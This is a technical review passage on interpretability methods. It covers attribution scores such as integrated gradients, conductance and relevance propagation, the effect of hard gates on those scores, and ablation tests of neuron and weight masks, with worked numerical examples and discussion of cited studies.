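These scores add up to exactly 1.76, the difference between the actual and baseline outputs. This property is called completeness. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) traces it to the fundamental theorem for line integrals, under which adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. The theorem doesn't hold if the output jumps.

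The straight line passes through combinations that the network never produces. Halfway along, P is 1 and Q is 0.5, but whenever P is really 1, Q is 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues' alternative, conductance, moves the network's input in a straight line and lets the neurons follow. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that a simple sum approximates it:

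conductance = sum over small steps of (∂y/∂a × change in a during the step)

As x goes from 0 to 1, only P changes, so P gets all the credit for the output's rise to 1.76. As x goes from 1 to 2, P gains another 2.18 and Q gets −2.18, which cancel, so the output stays the same. The final scores are 3.94 for P and −2.18 for Q.

Shrikumar and colleagues call their calculation Neuron Integrated Gradients, which is easy to confuse with the straight-line version above. A third version averages the gradient over the input's path and multiplies that average by the neuron's total change. It gives 3.94 and −1.97, which add up to 1.97 instead of 1.76. A paper that reports "integrated gradients" for neurons therefore needs to specify which formula it used.

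### Relevance propagation

Integrated gradients needs a gradient at every step along the path. RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, built it on an older family of methods that pass an output's score backwards through the layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied it to individual neurons in language models:

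RelP = a × (∂y/∂a with the gates held fixed)

For a SiLU neuron, this means calculating σ(z) for the actual input and treating it as a constant. R's gate is 0.88, so P's score is 2 × 2 × 0.88 = 3.52. Arora and colleagues also treat the attention weights and the scaling factors in normalisation layers as constants.

Gradient × input double-counts the output of a SwiGLU neuron because the neuron multiplies two weighted sums that both depend on the input. Suppose the sums are 3x and 2x, with the SiLU gate held at 1. At x = 1 the neuron outputs 6, but gradient × input gives 12. Halving the gradient at each such product corrects this. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores in each layer then add up to the output, assuming the layers have no biases. If they do, part of the output comes from the biases.

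| Method | P | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution (to z) | +4 | −2 | 2 |
| Gradient × activation | +4.36 | −2.18 | 2.18 |
| Integrated gradients | +3.52 | −1.76 | 1.76 |
| Conductance | +3.94 | −2.18 | 1.76 |
| RelP | +3.52 | −1.76 | 1.76 |

RelP and integrated gradients agree here because only one SiLU neuron follows P and Q and the baseline is zero. They generally differ in deeper networks.

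### How well the scores predict interventions

One way to compare the methods is to change a neuron and see which score best predicts the effect. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this with filters (channels) in an image network. For each of 100 photographs, they removed the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time. The correlation between score and effect was 0.92 for gradient × activation, 0.79 for conductance and only 0.07 for activation alone. They caution that removing one filter at a time favours gradient × activation.

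Conductance did better at finding filters that identify a class of images. Classifiers that used only five filters were 68.9% accurate with filters chosen by conductance, 56.9% with gradient × activation and 46.5% with activation. In both tests, how strongly a filter fired was a poor guide to its importance.

In large language models, plain gradients can fail badly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured the effects of replacing parts of a model's calculation with values from a similar sentence that had two names swapped. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's neuron layers, plain gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, against 0.956 for RelP. But RelP isn't always more accurate. On a benchmark for finding important attention heads and whole neuron layers, Arora and colleagues found that RelP and the best plain-gradient method had the same average error on Llama 3.1 (0.08,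 against 0.74 for random choices).

### What hard gates do to the scores

Suppose a neuron outputs 3 when its gate is open and 0 when it is closed. If the gate's score e rises from −1 to 1, the gate opens, and this alone raises the output from 0 to 3. But a hard gate's gradient is zero, so gradient-based attribution gives e no credit, even if we average the gradient over many points along the path. If a separate network controls the gates, this method would give that network no credit, even though it determines which neurons are active.

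A very sharp soft gate is not much better in practice. With a sharpness of 100, almost the whole change happens within 0.05 of e = 0. The correct score for e is 3, but a ten-step sum gives 15 if one step falls exactly at 0, and 0.005 if the nearest steps are at −0.1 and 0.1.

Hard gates can also break completeness. Suppose R's soft gate is replaced with a hard one that opens above 1:

y = z × 1(z > 1)

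With an input of 2, z is still 2 and the output is now 2. As z goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so the gradients account for a rise of 1. The other 1 comes from the jump at the cut-off, where the output goes straight from 0 to 1.

| Method | P | Q | Total (output is 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | +4 | −2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | +2 | −1 | 1 |
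| Conductance | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| RelP, with R's gate fixed | +4 | −2 | 2 |

The same happens with any JumpReLU neuron, including a hardened TauGate neuron with a positive threshold. ReLU has a kink at its cut-off but no jump, so integrated gradients remains complete in an ordinary ReLU network.

Gradient × activation gives the right total here, but only by treating R as permanently on. With an input of 0.45, z is 0.9 and R is off, so every score is zero. Raising the input to 0.51 would turn R on and lift the output to 1.02, but the scores don't show this.

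### Three ways to handle the jump

The most direct remedy is to add the jump to the total. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) developed this method in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* for credit-scoring models that combine neural networks with decision trees, whose outputs change in steps. They integrate the gradients between jumps, then add the size of each jump. If a jump depends on only one variable, that variable gets all the credit. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) describes this as matching intuition. In the example, z gets 1 from the gradients and 1 from the jump.

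Dividing the jump between P and Q is harder. Under conductance, R's gate opens at x = 0.5, while Q is still inactive, so P gets the whole jump and the scores become +4 and −2. Under integrated gradients, P and Q change together, and splitting the jump in proportion to their effects on z gives +2 and −1, which also brings the scores to +4 and −2. But Merrill and colleagues warn that other smooth approximations of the same jump would split it differently. Their proof that only one division is correct covers cut-offs on individual variables, whereas a neuron's cut-off applies to a weighted sum.

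Another remedy keeps the hard gate for computing the answer but uses a soft one for calculating scores. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) justifies the soft gate as an average over similar inputs. If z varies around its current value according to a bell curve, averaging the hard gates gives a soft one, as in GELU. With a cut-off of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a neuron at z = 0.9 has an average gate of 0.46, so the inputs that nearly turned it on get some credit.

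The drawback is that the scores no longer add up to the exact output. R's average gate at z = 2 is 0.84, so P and Q get scores of 3.37 and −1.68, which add up to 1.68 instead of 2. Satkiewicz and colleagues tested their method on heatmaps showing which pixels mattered to three image networks. It beat the matching gradient method in 46 of 60 comparisons, which is encouraging, but none of the comparisons tested scores for hidden neurons.

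*Jumping Ahead* uses a similar average to train JumpReLU's thresholds. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* notes that ordinary gradients can't train them. The average error over many inputs changes smoothly with the threshold, because moving it slightly switches the unit on or off for only a few inputs. The substitute gradient is therefore non-zero only when z is very close to the threshold, and it grows with the height of the jump.

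The remaining option is to hold the gates fixed, as RelP does, and say so. With its gates fixed, a ReLU network is linear apart from its biases, so the contributions are exact and easy to calculate. They show how much each neuron added given the mask, but not why each neuron was on or off. Holding the gates fixed is probably the best default for a hard mask, as long as the builder also reports how close each neuron was to its cut-off and how much the output would jump if its gate flipped.

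### Contributions that don't add up

Completeness doesn't make contributions independent. Consider a neuron with two inputs:

N = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

If both inputs are 1, N outputs 1. Setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so each input appears responsible for the entire output, and the two effects add up to 2. Integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each input, which gives the correct total of 1, but removing an input never changes the output by 0.5.

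Researchers can measure how far two effects are from adding up by removing the parts separately and together. Wang (2026), in *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks*, writes this as:

interaction = output with both − output without the first − output without the second + output with neither

A result of 0 means the effects add. Here the result is 1, because the inputs have an effect only together. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the result is −1, because either input is enough for an output of 1, so removing just one has no effect. A layer of 128 neurons has 8,128 pairs to check, and larger groups can interact too.

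Single removals can be misleading, as in the earlier network with the soft gate. Switching off P lowers the output by 2.00, and switching off Q raises it by 2.17. These effects add up to a rise of 0.17, but switching off both lowers the output by 1.76.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether scores predict the effect of removing a group of neurons. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they took the 10% of neurons that differed most from their baseline values and reset them all to those values. Conductance predicted the resulting change no better than the gradient multiplied by each neuron's difference from its baseline, with average errors in the second layer of 255.5 and 255.3. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, reduced the error to 145.7 with rules designed partly to handle effects that cancel. So even when the scores for a whole layer add up correctly, the summed scores of some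 of its neurons may not predict their combined effect.

### A silent neuron can matter

The neuron N can also help compute XOR:

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2N

When the inputs are 1 and 0, N outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. When both inputs are 1, N outputs 1 and the network outputs 0. The first answer therefore depends on N being off, but N's direct contribution to it is 0 × (−2) = 0. The other methods also assign N a contribution of zero if they measure from a baseline of zero.

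With a different baseline, a silent neuron can get credit. Compared with the inputs 1 and 1, N has fallen from 1 to 0, which contributes (0 − 1) × (−2) = +2. The second input has also fallen from 1 to 0, which contributes −1, and the two contributions add up to the output's rise from 0 to 1. Lundstrom and colleagues describe the same issue with images, where black pixels get no credit against a black baseline, even if they help a network recognise a blackbird.

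The choice of baseline therefore determines what the scores measure. Arora and colleagues used both kinds, comparing each neuron's value either with zero or with its value on a matching sentence. A neuron can get credit for staying silent only in the second comparison.

### Subject–verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues used these scores to find the neurons that help Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct form to the incorrect one. For each of four sentence patterns, they scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and kept those with the highest scores. They then tested the list on 40 new pairs, setting every other neuron to its average value:

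share retained = (preference with the list − preference with no neurons) / (preference of the full model − preference with no neurons)

"No neurons" means all neurons are set to their averages. A good list should retain a share near 1, and setting only the listed neurons to their averages should leave a share near 0.

With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, counting the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. The model has about 459,000 neurons for each token. A firing mask would give a much longer list, since SiLU neurons are almost never exactly zero. Contribution scores left out neurons that were active but irrelevant to the choice of verb, which a firing cut-off can't easily do.

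Researchers often use sparse autoencoders because they expect lists of neurons to be much longer than lists of autoencoder features. That expectation came partly from earlier comparisons that used the layer's outputs, in which the contributions of many neurons are already mixed. Scoring the neurons themselves shortened the lists about a hundredfold. With integrated gradients, the neuron lists were still somewhat longer than the feature lists, but RelP closed the gap. Using neurons also avoids the error that autoencoders introduce by reproducing a model's internal values only approximately.

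The result is strong evidence that a short list of neurons can control a narrow behaviour, but weaker evidence that the list explains how the model does it. This is because the sentences follow four simple templates and the list leaves out the connections between neurons. When Arora and colleagues also selected connections, they needed about 100,000 among 1,000 neurons to retain more than 80% of the model's preference.

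A second task, naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, gives a better idea of what an explanation might involve. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete list still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

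### Consistent rankings can be wrong

In *Faithfulness to Refusal* (July 2026), Eswar, Seth and colleagues compared seven ways of ranking the parts of five language models. Each part was one row of a weight table, which produces a single value in an attention or neuron layer, so it could be smaller than a neuron as defined here. They set the lowest-ranked rows to zero in one test and the highest-ranked rows in another, measuring perplexity each time without retraining. With a good ranking, perplexity should rise little in the first test and a lot in the second.

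The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of the rows removed. The second column compares rankings based on 8 text samples with rankings based on 128. A value of 1 means the order is the same.

| Ranking based on | Consistency | Perplexity without lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without highest-ranked rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Weights and activations (Wanda) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
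| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| The last two combined | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |

The two most consistent rankings were the worst at finding rows the model could do without. Average activation, the closest of these to a list of which neurons fire most, gave nearly the same order every time but still marked vital rows as dispensable. Repeat runs can show that a ranking is unstable, but a stable ranking can still be wrong.

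The attribution methods did far better than the rankings that didn't use attribution, though removing 30% of the rows hurt the model even with the best of them. Average accuracy on eight standard tests was 39% with the combined ranking and about 28% with the rankings that didn't use attribution.

One of the study's controls also casts doubt on relevance propagation. Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as a given method had, but chose them at random within the layer. For integrated gradients, this raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301, so its choice of rows mattered. For relevance propagation, random rows gave 459, better than the method's own 830. In this test, its advantage over the simpler rankings seems to have come from how many rows it removed from each layer rather than which ones.

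The study shows which rankings identify rows that matter, but it doesn't establish that any particular row is necessary. Eswar and colleagues say that different sets of rows may have the same effect.

### Firing and contributing in an image network

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how far activity and contribution diverge in ResNet-50. They used integrated gradients to calculate each hidden neuron's contribution to the network's top answer on 50,000 photographs, then summed the contributions within each channel.

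In every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. Many channels were evidently active without having much effect on the answer. Contributions can also be negative, even though ReLU activations can't, and some highly active neurons lowered the score of the class the network chose. A mask would mark these neurons as on, just like the ones that supported the answer.

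The same channel may also help in one part of an image and hurt in another, and its total can hide this. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions tended to have large negative ones too. This link was weaker in later layers, where channels more often contributed mainly in one direction, so a single score per channel is more informative there.

Melander and colleagues also checked whether contributions identify the channels that matter for a particular class. They trained one sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that contribute together and another to find groups that are active together. They could eliminate the network's ability to recognise a class by removing fewer channels when they chose them by contribution than when they chose them by activation. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy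 on others largely unchanged.

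## Testing the mask by switching neurons off

Attribution scores estimate what each neuron did. Ablation is a more direct test, in which researchers switch neurons off, run the network again and see what changes. It can expose a bad list of neurons, but careless versions give almost any list a perfect score.

### Keep the list, then remove it

If a mask explains a computation, the neurons on it should be enough to do the job (sufficiency), and the network should fail without them (necessity). Let P(S) be the network's performance when only the neurons in the set S work normally and a replacement value stands in for each of the others. For a mask M:

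sufficiency = (P(M) − P(none)) / (P(all) − P(none))

necessity = (P(all) − P(all except M)) / (P(all) − P(none))

Sufficiency is the same measure as the "share retained" in the Llama experiment. Sufficiency and necessity should both be close to 1. Suppose accuracy is 90% with all neurons, 10% with none, 82% with only the listed ones and 50% with only the unlisted ones. Sufficiency is then 0.9, but necessity is only 0.5, because the unlisted neurons alone recover half of the accuracy lost when all neurons are off.

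The sufficiency and necessity scores can disagree completely. If neurons A and B are copies and the network needs only one of them, A is sufficient but not necessary. A becomes necessary but not sufficient if the network needs both at once.

Even a sufficient mask may describe something the full network doesn't normally do. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) studied networks that rely on misleading cues. One network had learned to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and its internal values grouped the photographs partly by gender. Le and colleagues searched for weight masks that would break up such groupings. The masked networks depended less on the cues and could still do the task. Someone who saw only the mask and its accuracy would wrongly conclude that the original network ignored gender.

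### What to put in a neuron's place

"Off" can mean several things. The usual choices are:

- zero
- the neuron's mean output over a set of inputs
- a resampled value, meaning the neuron's output on another input chosen at random.

Suppose a neuron outputs 9 for half the inputs and 11 for the other half. Its output shows only which half an input belongs to, through a difference of 2. Setting the neuron to its mean of 10 changes the output by 1. Setting it to zero changes the output by 9 or 11, and most of that change comes from removing a constant that later layers depend on.

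The mean can be the worse choice for a neuron that is usually silent. If it outputs 0 for 90% of inputs and 10 for the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never produces.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the neuron conveyed about this input. Spoofing happens when the replacement misleads later layers, for instance by making them treat the input as a different one. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant that changes the network's outputs least:

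best constant = the value of a that minimises the average difference between the outputs with the neuron set to a and the original outputs

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. A resampled value, for example, is a random mixture of constants, so on average it does at least as much damage as the best constant in the mixture. Any extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.

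The extra damage can be most of the total. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model has to supply the other name. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 17.7% as much as using a resampled value and 33.0% as much as using the mean. The components were attention heads and whole neuron layers, so the figures for single neurons could be quite different.

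The choice of replacement value also affects how many components seem necessary. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a language model needed more components to perform well when the removed ones were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with means.

In a network trained with hard gates, zero is the natural value for a switched-off neuron because closed gates already produce it. In other networks, the mean is usually safer, and whoever builds the mask should report results for both zero and the mean. Finding the best constant takes extra training, and a long list of neurons requires fitting many constants at once, so the final test should use inputs that weren't used for the fitting.

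Any result also needs a baseline from random sets of the same size. If removing ten listed neurons lowers accuracy by 6 points and removing ten random ones lowers it by 5, the listed neurons matter little more than random ones. The random neurons should come from the same layers and be on about as often as the listed ones. Otherwise many of them will be off, and removing them will have no effect.

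### Silent neurons pass the test for free

When a hard gate is closed, its neuron already outputs 0, so setting the neuron to 0 changes nothing. For any single input, keeping only the neurons in the mask therefore reproduces the original output exactly. Sufficiency is always 1, even in an untrained network, as it is in every ordinary ReLU network.

Some versions of the test can fail, which makes them worth running:

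- Remove the neurons that are on.
- Make one list for a whole task from some inputs and test it on others, where neurons left off the list may be active.
- Give silent neurons a value other than zero.

Setting a neuron to its mean can show when the network's answer depends on that neuron being off. In the XOR network, neuron N has a mean of 0.25 over the four possible inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 0, setting N to 0.25 lowers the answer from 1 to 0.5, whereas setting it to zero changes nothing because N is already off.

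Keeping only the listed neurons would have been a real test of TauGate's lists, because their cut-off of 0.9 may have left out many active neurons.

### Later layers can hide the damage

A neuron can matter even if removing it does little, because later layers may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training and so might be expected to teach it to compensate.

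This can happen when a later neuron cancels part of the removed neuron's effect, because the cancellation disappears too. Suppose neuron A adds 3 to the score for the right answer. A later neuron, E, computes ReLU(A − 1) and has an outgoing weight of −1, so it subtracts 2 and leaves a score of 1. Removing A also sets E to 0, so the score falls from 1 to 0, a drop of only 1 even though A contributed 3.

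*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes this pattern in real models. When the researchers removed an attention head, some neurons in the last layer changed their contribution to the answer. In most of the cases examined, the neurons that compensated most had contributed negatively to the answer before the removal. About 60% of the layer's neurons barely changed, but the rest changed somewhat, so the repair doesn't come from just a few neurons.

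A builder can measure the repair by removing a neuron twice, once normally and once with all later neurons held at their original values. In the example, removing A lowers the score by 1 in the normal run and by 3 with E held at 2. The drop of 1 measures how much the network depends on A, and the drop of 3 measures how much A contributed. Someone who looks only at the smaller drop may dismiss a neuron that normally contributes a lot.

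### A pattern that predicts when a layer matters

In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, neuron 2123 tends to fire when the seven usual neurons don't. These eight neurons are a useful test case because their firing is so regular. In the March 2026 paper that described them, Balogh sorted about 500,000 tokens by how many of the seven fired. He then set the whole layer's output to zero and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

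| Usual neurons firing | Share of tokens | Perplexity | Perplexity without the layer | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% |

The increase gets smaller with every additional neuron that fires, including at the counts left out of the table. A short list of on/off values therefore predicts fairly well how much the layer matters for a token. The tokens at the top of the table are rare, though. Tokens with none of the seven neurons firing account for about 5% of the total harm from removing the layer, compared with about 16% for tokens with all seven firing. These shares come from converting the perplexities back to error per token and multiplying by the number of tokens.

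Zeroing neuron 2123 had an effect of under 0.1% at each of these levels. Forcing it on when the usual neurons were firing had no measurable effect. Balogh compares the neuron to a display that shows the result of a vote, because removing the display doesn't change the result.

That rules out a master switch, but neuron 2123 could still be important compared with the rest of its layer. Removing all 3,072 neurons raises perplexity by 16.9%, or about 0.006% per neuron if the effect were spread evenly. Removing one neuron could have more than ten times that average effect and still raise perplexity by less than 0.1%.

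### How unusual is the pattern?

Balogh describes neuron 2123 and the seven usual neurons as 93–98% mutually exclusive and calls this a hard "IF/ELSE" rule. The figure is the share of tokens on which only one neuron of a pair fires, out of those on which at least one does. It is high partly because neuron 2123 fires on only 11.3% of tokens. Neuron 2, one of the usual seven, fires on 78.3%. If the two fired independently, the figure would still be 89%, compared with the 95.7% Balogh measured. Neuron 2 fires on about a third of the tokens that activate neuron 2123, which is well below its usual rate but too often for a hard if/else rule.

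The link between the full set of seven and neuron 2123 is more convincing. Neuron 2123's firing rate is 94.3 percentage points lower when all seven fire than when none do. Balogh drew 1,000 random sets, each with seven often-active neurons and one rarely active neuron, and the largest difference was 53.5 points. By contrast, 220 of those sets scored higher than the original set on mutual exclusivity.

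In the untrained copy of GPT-2 Small, where this link disappeared, neuron 2123 fired for about 78% of tokens regardless of how many of the seven were on. This control is weaker than it seems, because Balogh apparently looked at the same neuron numbers in the copy. He had found the original eight by searching the trained layer for the neurons whose firing changed most between easy and hard tokens, and a fair control would repeat that search on the untrained copy. The random draws have the same limitation.

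The test on larger models also reused the small model's neuron numbers, which don't carry over from one model to another. Balogh reports that the pattern doesn't appear cleanly in GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) or GPT-2 Large (774 million). In GPT-2 Medium, he also looked at a layer halfway through the model instead of the last one. These tests provide little evidence about whether the larger models have similar patterns among other neurons, so for now the finding applies to one small model.

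### Big outputs with small effects

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, April 2026) sorts 20 of the same layer's neurons into three groups by how often they fire with neuron 2123. It compares how much each group adds to the layer's output on those tokens with what happens to the model when that group is set to zero.

| Group | Neurons | Share of output size | Change in perplexity without it |
|---|---|---|---|
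| Core | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |
| All three | 20 | – | +2.1% |

The core group produces more than half of the output but hardly affects the predictions on average. It mainly raises the scores of common words such as "the" and "and", which Balogh thinks the rest of the model already favours. The average also combines opposite effects, since removing the core raises perplexity by 2.4% when few of the usual neurons fire and lowers it by 0.4% when most of them do.

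Removing all 20 neurons together does more harm than the sum of the effects of removing each group separately (2.1% against 1.2%), so the groups partly compensate for each other's removal. Balogh gives no results for random groups of the same size. A rough comparison suggests that the 20 matter, since they are 0.7% of the layer's neurons but account for about an eighth of the harm from removing the whole layer.

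Balogh also suggests skipping the layer when all seven usual neurons fire, because on those tokens it lowers the average probability of the correct next token by 0.02. In his March results, however, removing the layer for such tokens raises perplexity by 10.1%. Both results can be true, because the same layer can appear helpful or harmful in a removal test depending on the measure. Suppose the layer changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.9 and 0.01 to 0.8 and 0.05. The average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but perplexity improves from 10.5 to 5 because it is much more sensitive to very low probabilities.

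### Testing "knowledge neurons"

Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that certain neurons in BERT, an earlier language model, store facts. They identified these "knowledge neurons" with integrated gradients. Balogh applied the method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts, and set the 20 top-scoring neurons for each prompt to zero.

Switching those neurons off raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points, with increases for 17 of the 20 prompts. If the neurons stored the facts, the probability should have fallen. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 prompts, which would be odd if each fact had its own neurons. Balogh concludes that they push the model towards common words and interfere with facts supplied by the attention layers. In five pairs of prompts, he also copied the top neurons' values from one country's prompt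 to the other's, but this never made the model give the first country's capital.

This is good evidence against fact storage in these particular neurons, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients misjudged them. When the method raises one neuron from zero to its actual value and leaves the others unchanged, the neuron's score equals the drop in the answer's probability from zeroing that neuron. A positive score means that zeroing the neuron alone would lower the probability, and a negative score means it would raise it. If Balogh ranked neurons by the absolute value of their scores, some of the top 20 may have had negative scores that correctly predicted the improvement. If all the scores were positive, the neurons must interact strongly. The paper doesn't specify whether the ranking ignored the sign.

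### Two firing rates for neuron 2123

At a cut-off of 0.1, the March paper reports a firing rate of 11.3% for neuron 2123, and the April paper reports 70.9%. The April paper ignores the sign of the output, so it also counts values below −0.1. GELU produces such values when its input z is between about −1.5 and −0.25. If z is in that range for around 60% of tokens, counting these values would explain the difference.

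Two other figures in the April paper don't fit this explanation. The first is a large cluster of outputs near 0.3. GELU never goes below about −0.17, so outputs of that size must be positive, and the March paper should have counted them too. The second is the share of tokens for which the neuron exceeds 1.0, which is 11.3% in the April paper but 6.2% in the March paper. Taking the absolute value can't change this share, because the negative outputs are too small to reach 1.0.

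At least one of the papers therefore seems to contain an error, or they measured different quantities. The April groups depend on which tokens count as activating neuron 2123, so the discrepancy could affect their membership. Balogh has published code for both papers, and rerunning it should show which explanation is correct.

### Masks on weights, tested by removal

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) ran both the keep and the remove test on small networks. Their masks switch off individual weights, because two computations can use the same neuron but different weights. They froze each trained network and learned the masks with Gumbel noise and the straight-through estimator, penalising every weight kept.

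One task was to add each of two pairs of numbers modulo 100. The researchers learned a mask for each pair and tested each mask on both pairs. The table shows accuracy for an ordinary network and for an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input in steps. Random guessing would give 1%.

| Weights left in the network | Ordinary: pair 1 | Ordinary: pair 2 | LSTM: pair 1 | LSTM: pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
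| Only those in pair 1's mask | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in pair 1's mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

The mask is sufficient and nearly necessary for pair 1, but barely needed for pair 2. Few published masks do this well on both tests.

In a follow-up on the same task, Csordás and colleagues removed pair 1's weights from the hidden layers only. When they also limited the input and output layers to the weights that a mask for the full task had kept, the ordinary network's accuracy on pair 1 fell to 7%. When they left every input and output weight in place, accuracy stayed around 90%. The network evidently had other ways to compute the same answer that worked only with the extra connections, so a necessity score depends on what else remains in the network, and spare connections can lower it.

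In a network trained to add or multiply, the masks for the two operations overlapped more. Removing the multiplication weights reduced accuracy to 17% on multiplication and 20% on addition, because the operations shared many weights.

Csordás and colleagues also tested the mask search itself in two ways that others could copy. First, they edited a network so that both sums had to use the same hidden weights, and the masks overlapped almost completely, as expected. Second, they applied a mask to only the early or only the late layers. If the search had assembled a new computation, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Accuracy fell only slightly in nearly every case, which suggests that these masks found computations the networks already used.

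Csordás and colleagues' results on photographs are harder to interpret. They trained masks on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60% in a small network and by almost 100% in a larger one. Accuracy on the other classes barely changed. They conclude that some weights are solely responsible for one class. But if a mask is trained without aeroplanes, nothing in the training favours keeping the weights used to recognise them, and removing weights that make the network mistake birds for aeroplanes may improve its accuracy on birds. The test shows only that the network doesn't need the removed weights to recognise the other classes.

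### Gates trained to mean "removable"

Switching off everything outside the mask tests only one combination of removals, and the harmful effects of those removals can cancel. In the three-neuron network near the start, removing both B and C leaves the output at 1, so both look dispensable, but setting B to 90% of its strength and C to 20% changes the output to 1 + 3.6 − 0.8 = 3.8.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, avoid this problem by changing what a gate means. Their gate, g, is a limit on how far a part can be turned down without changing the network's output:

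multiplier = g + (1 − g) × r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1

The multiplier is always 1 when g = 1 and can be anything from 0 to 1 when g = 0. Training draws new random numbers at every step and penalises both high gates and any change in the output. A part can keep a low gate only if the output stays nearly the same when that part is partly or fully removed, in many combinations with other parts, so B and C would both need high gates.

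This is a strong reply to the complaint that a gate doesn't show what the network needs, because the method builds necessity into training. However, the gates act on pieces of weight tables rather than on neurons. The method splits each table into a sum of simpler tables, the pieces, which each detect one pattern in the inputs and respond with one pattern of outputs. A piece can involve many neurons, each of which can also belong to many other pieces.

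For example, one toy network had learned to approximate 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, too few for each function to have its own. The method found 100 pieces in the weights leading into the neurons, one per function. Each piece used several neurons, so a list of active neurons would have mixed the functions together.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a language model with 67 million parameters. Random removals had missed some harmful combinations, so the researchers added an adversary, a procedure that searches for the most damaging multipliers within the limits set by the gates. The model ended up using about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token.

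Hardening these gates noticeably raised the prediction error from the original model's 2.71. Keeping only the pieces with gates above zero raised it to 2.94, and using a cut-off of 0.5 raised it to 3.02. The original model had reached those levels after about 12% and 8% of its training, respectively. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could easily have made the hardened results almost perfect by training for them directly, but this would not have made the explanation any better.

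They illustrate why with an extreme case. Someone could invent, for each training input, a set of weights that gives the right output, and mark that set as important for that input alone. Keeping only the important set would reproduce every answer, even though the sets would have nothing to do with how the network works. Random multipliers reveal this because they leave the sets for other inputs partly switched on, and those sets interfere.

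A second network reads the model's hidden values and sets the gates. Its published dimensions imply roughly 500 million parameters, several times as many as the model it explains. Like any gating network, it could encode answers in which pieces it selects, though the random and adversarial removals make this harder.

The adversary's results also show that the gates are only approximately right. With 20 search steps, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical. With 320 steps it was 40.2, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can drastically change the output.

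Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring resistance to every possible removal would be too demanding. If 1,000 unused pieces each add or subtract 0.01, their effects nearly cancel, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones can shift the output by 5. They would rather require resistance to the removals someone might realistically make, though they don't yet know how strict the test should be.

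A builder can run a simpler version of this test on a neuron mask for a whole task. The builder leaves the listed neurons unchanged, multiplies each unlisted neuron's output by its own random number between 0 and 1, and repeats this with many draws and inputs. The worst result is worth reporting along with the average, because the average can look good even when a few combinations change the answer completely.

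## Small language models built to use few neurons at a time

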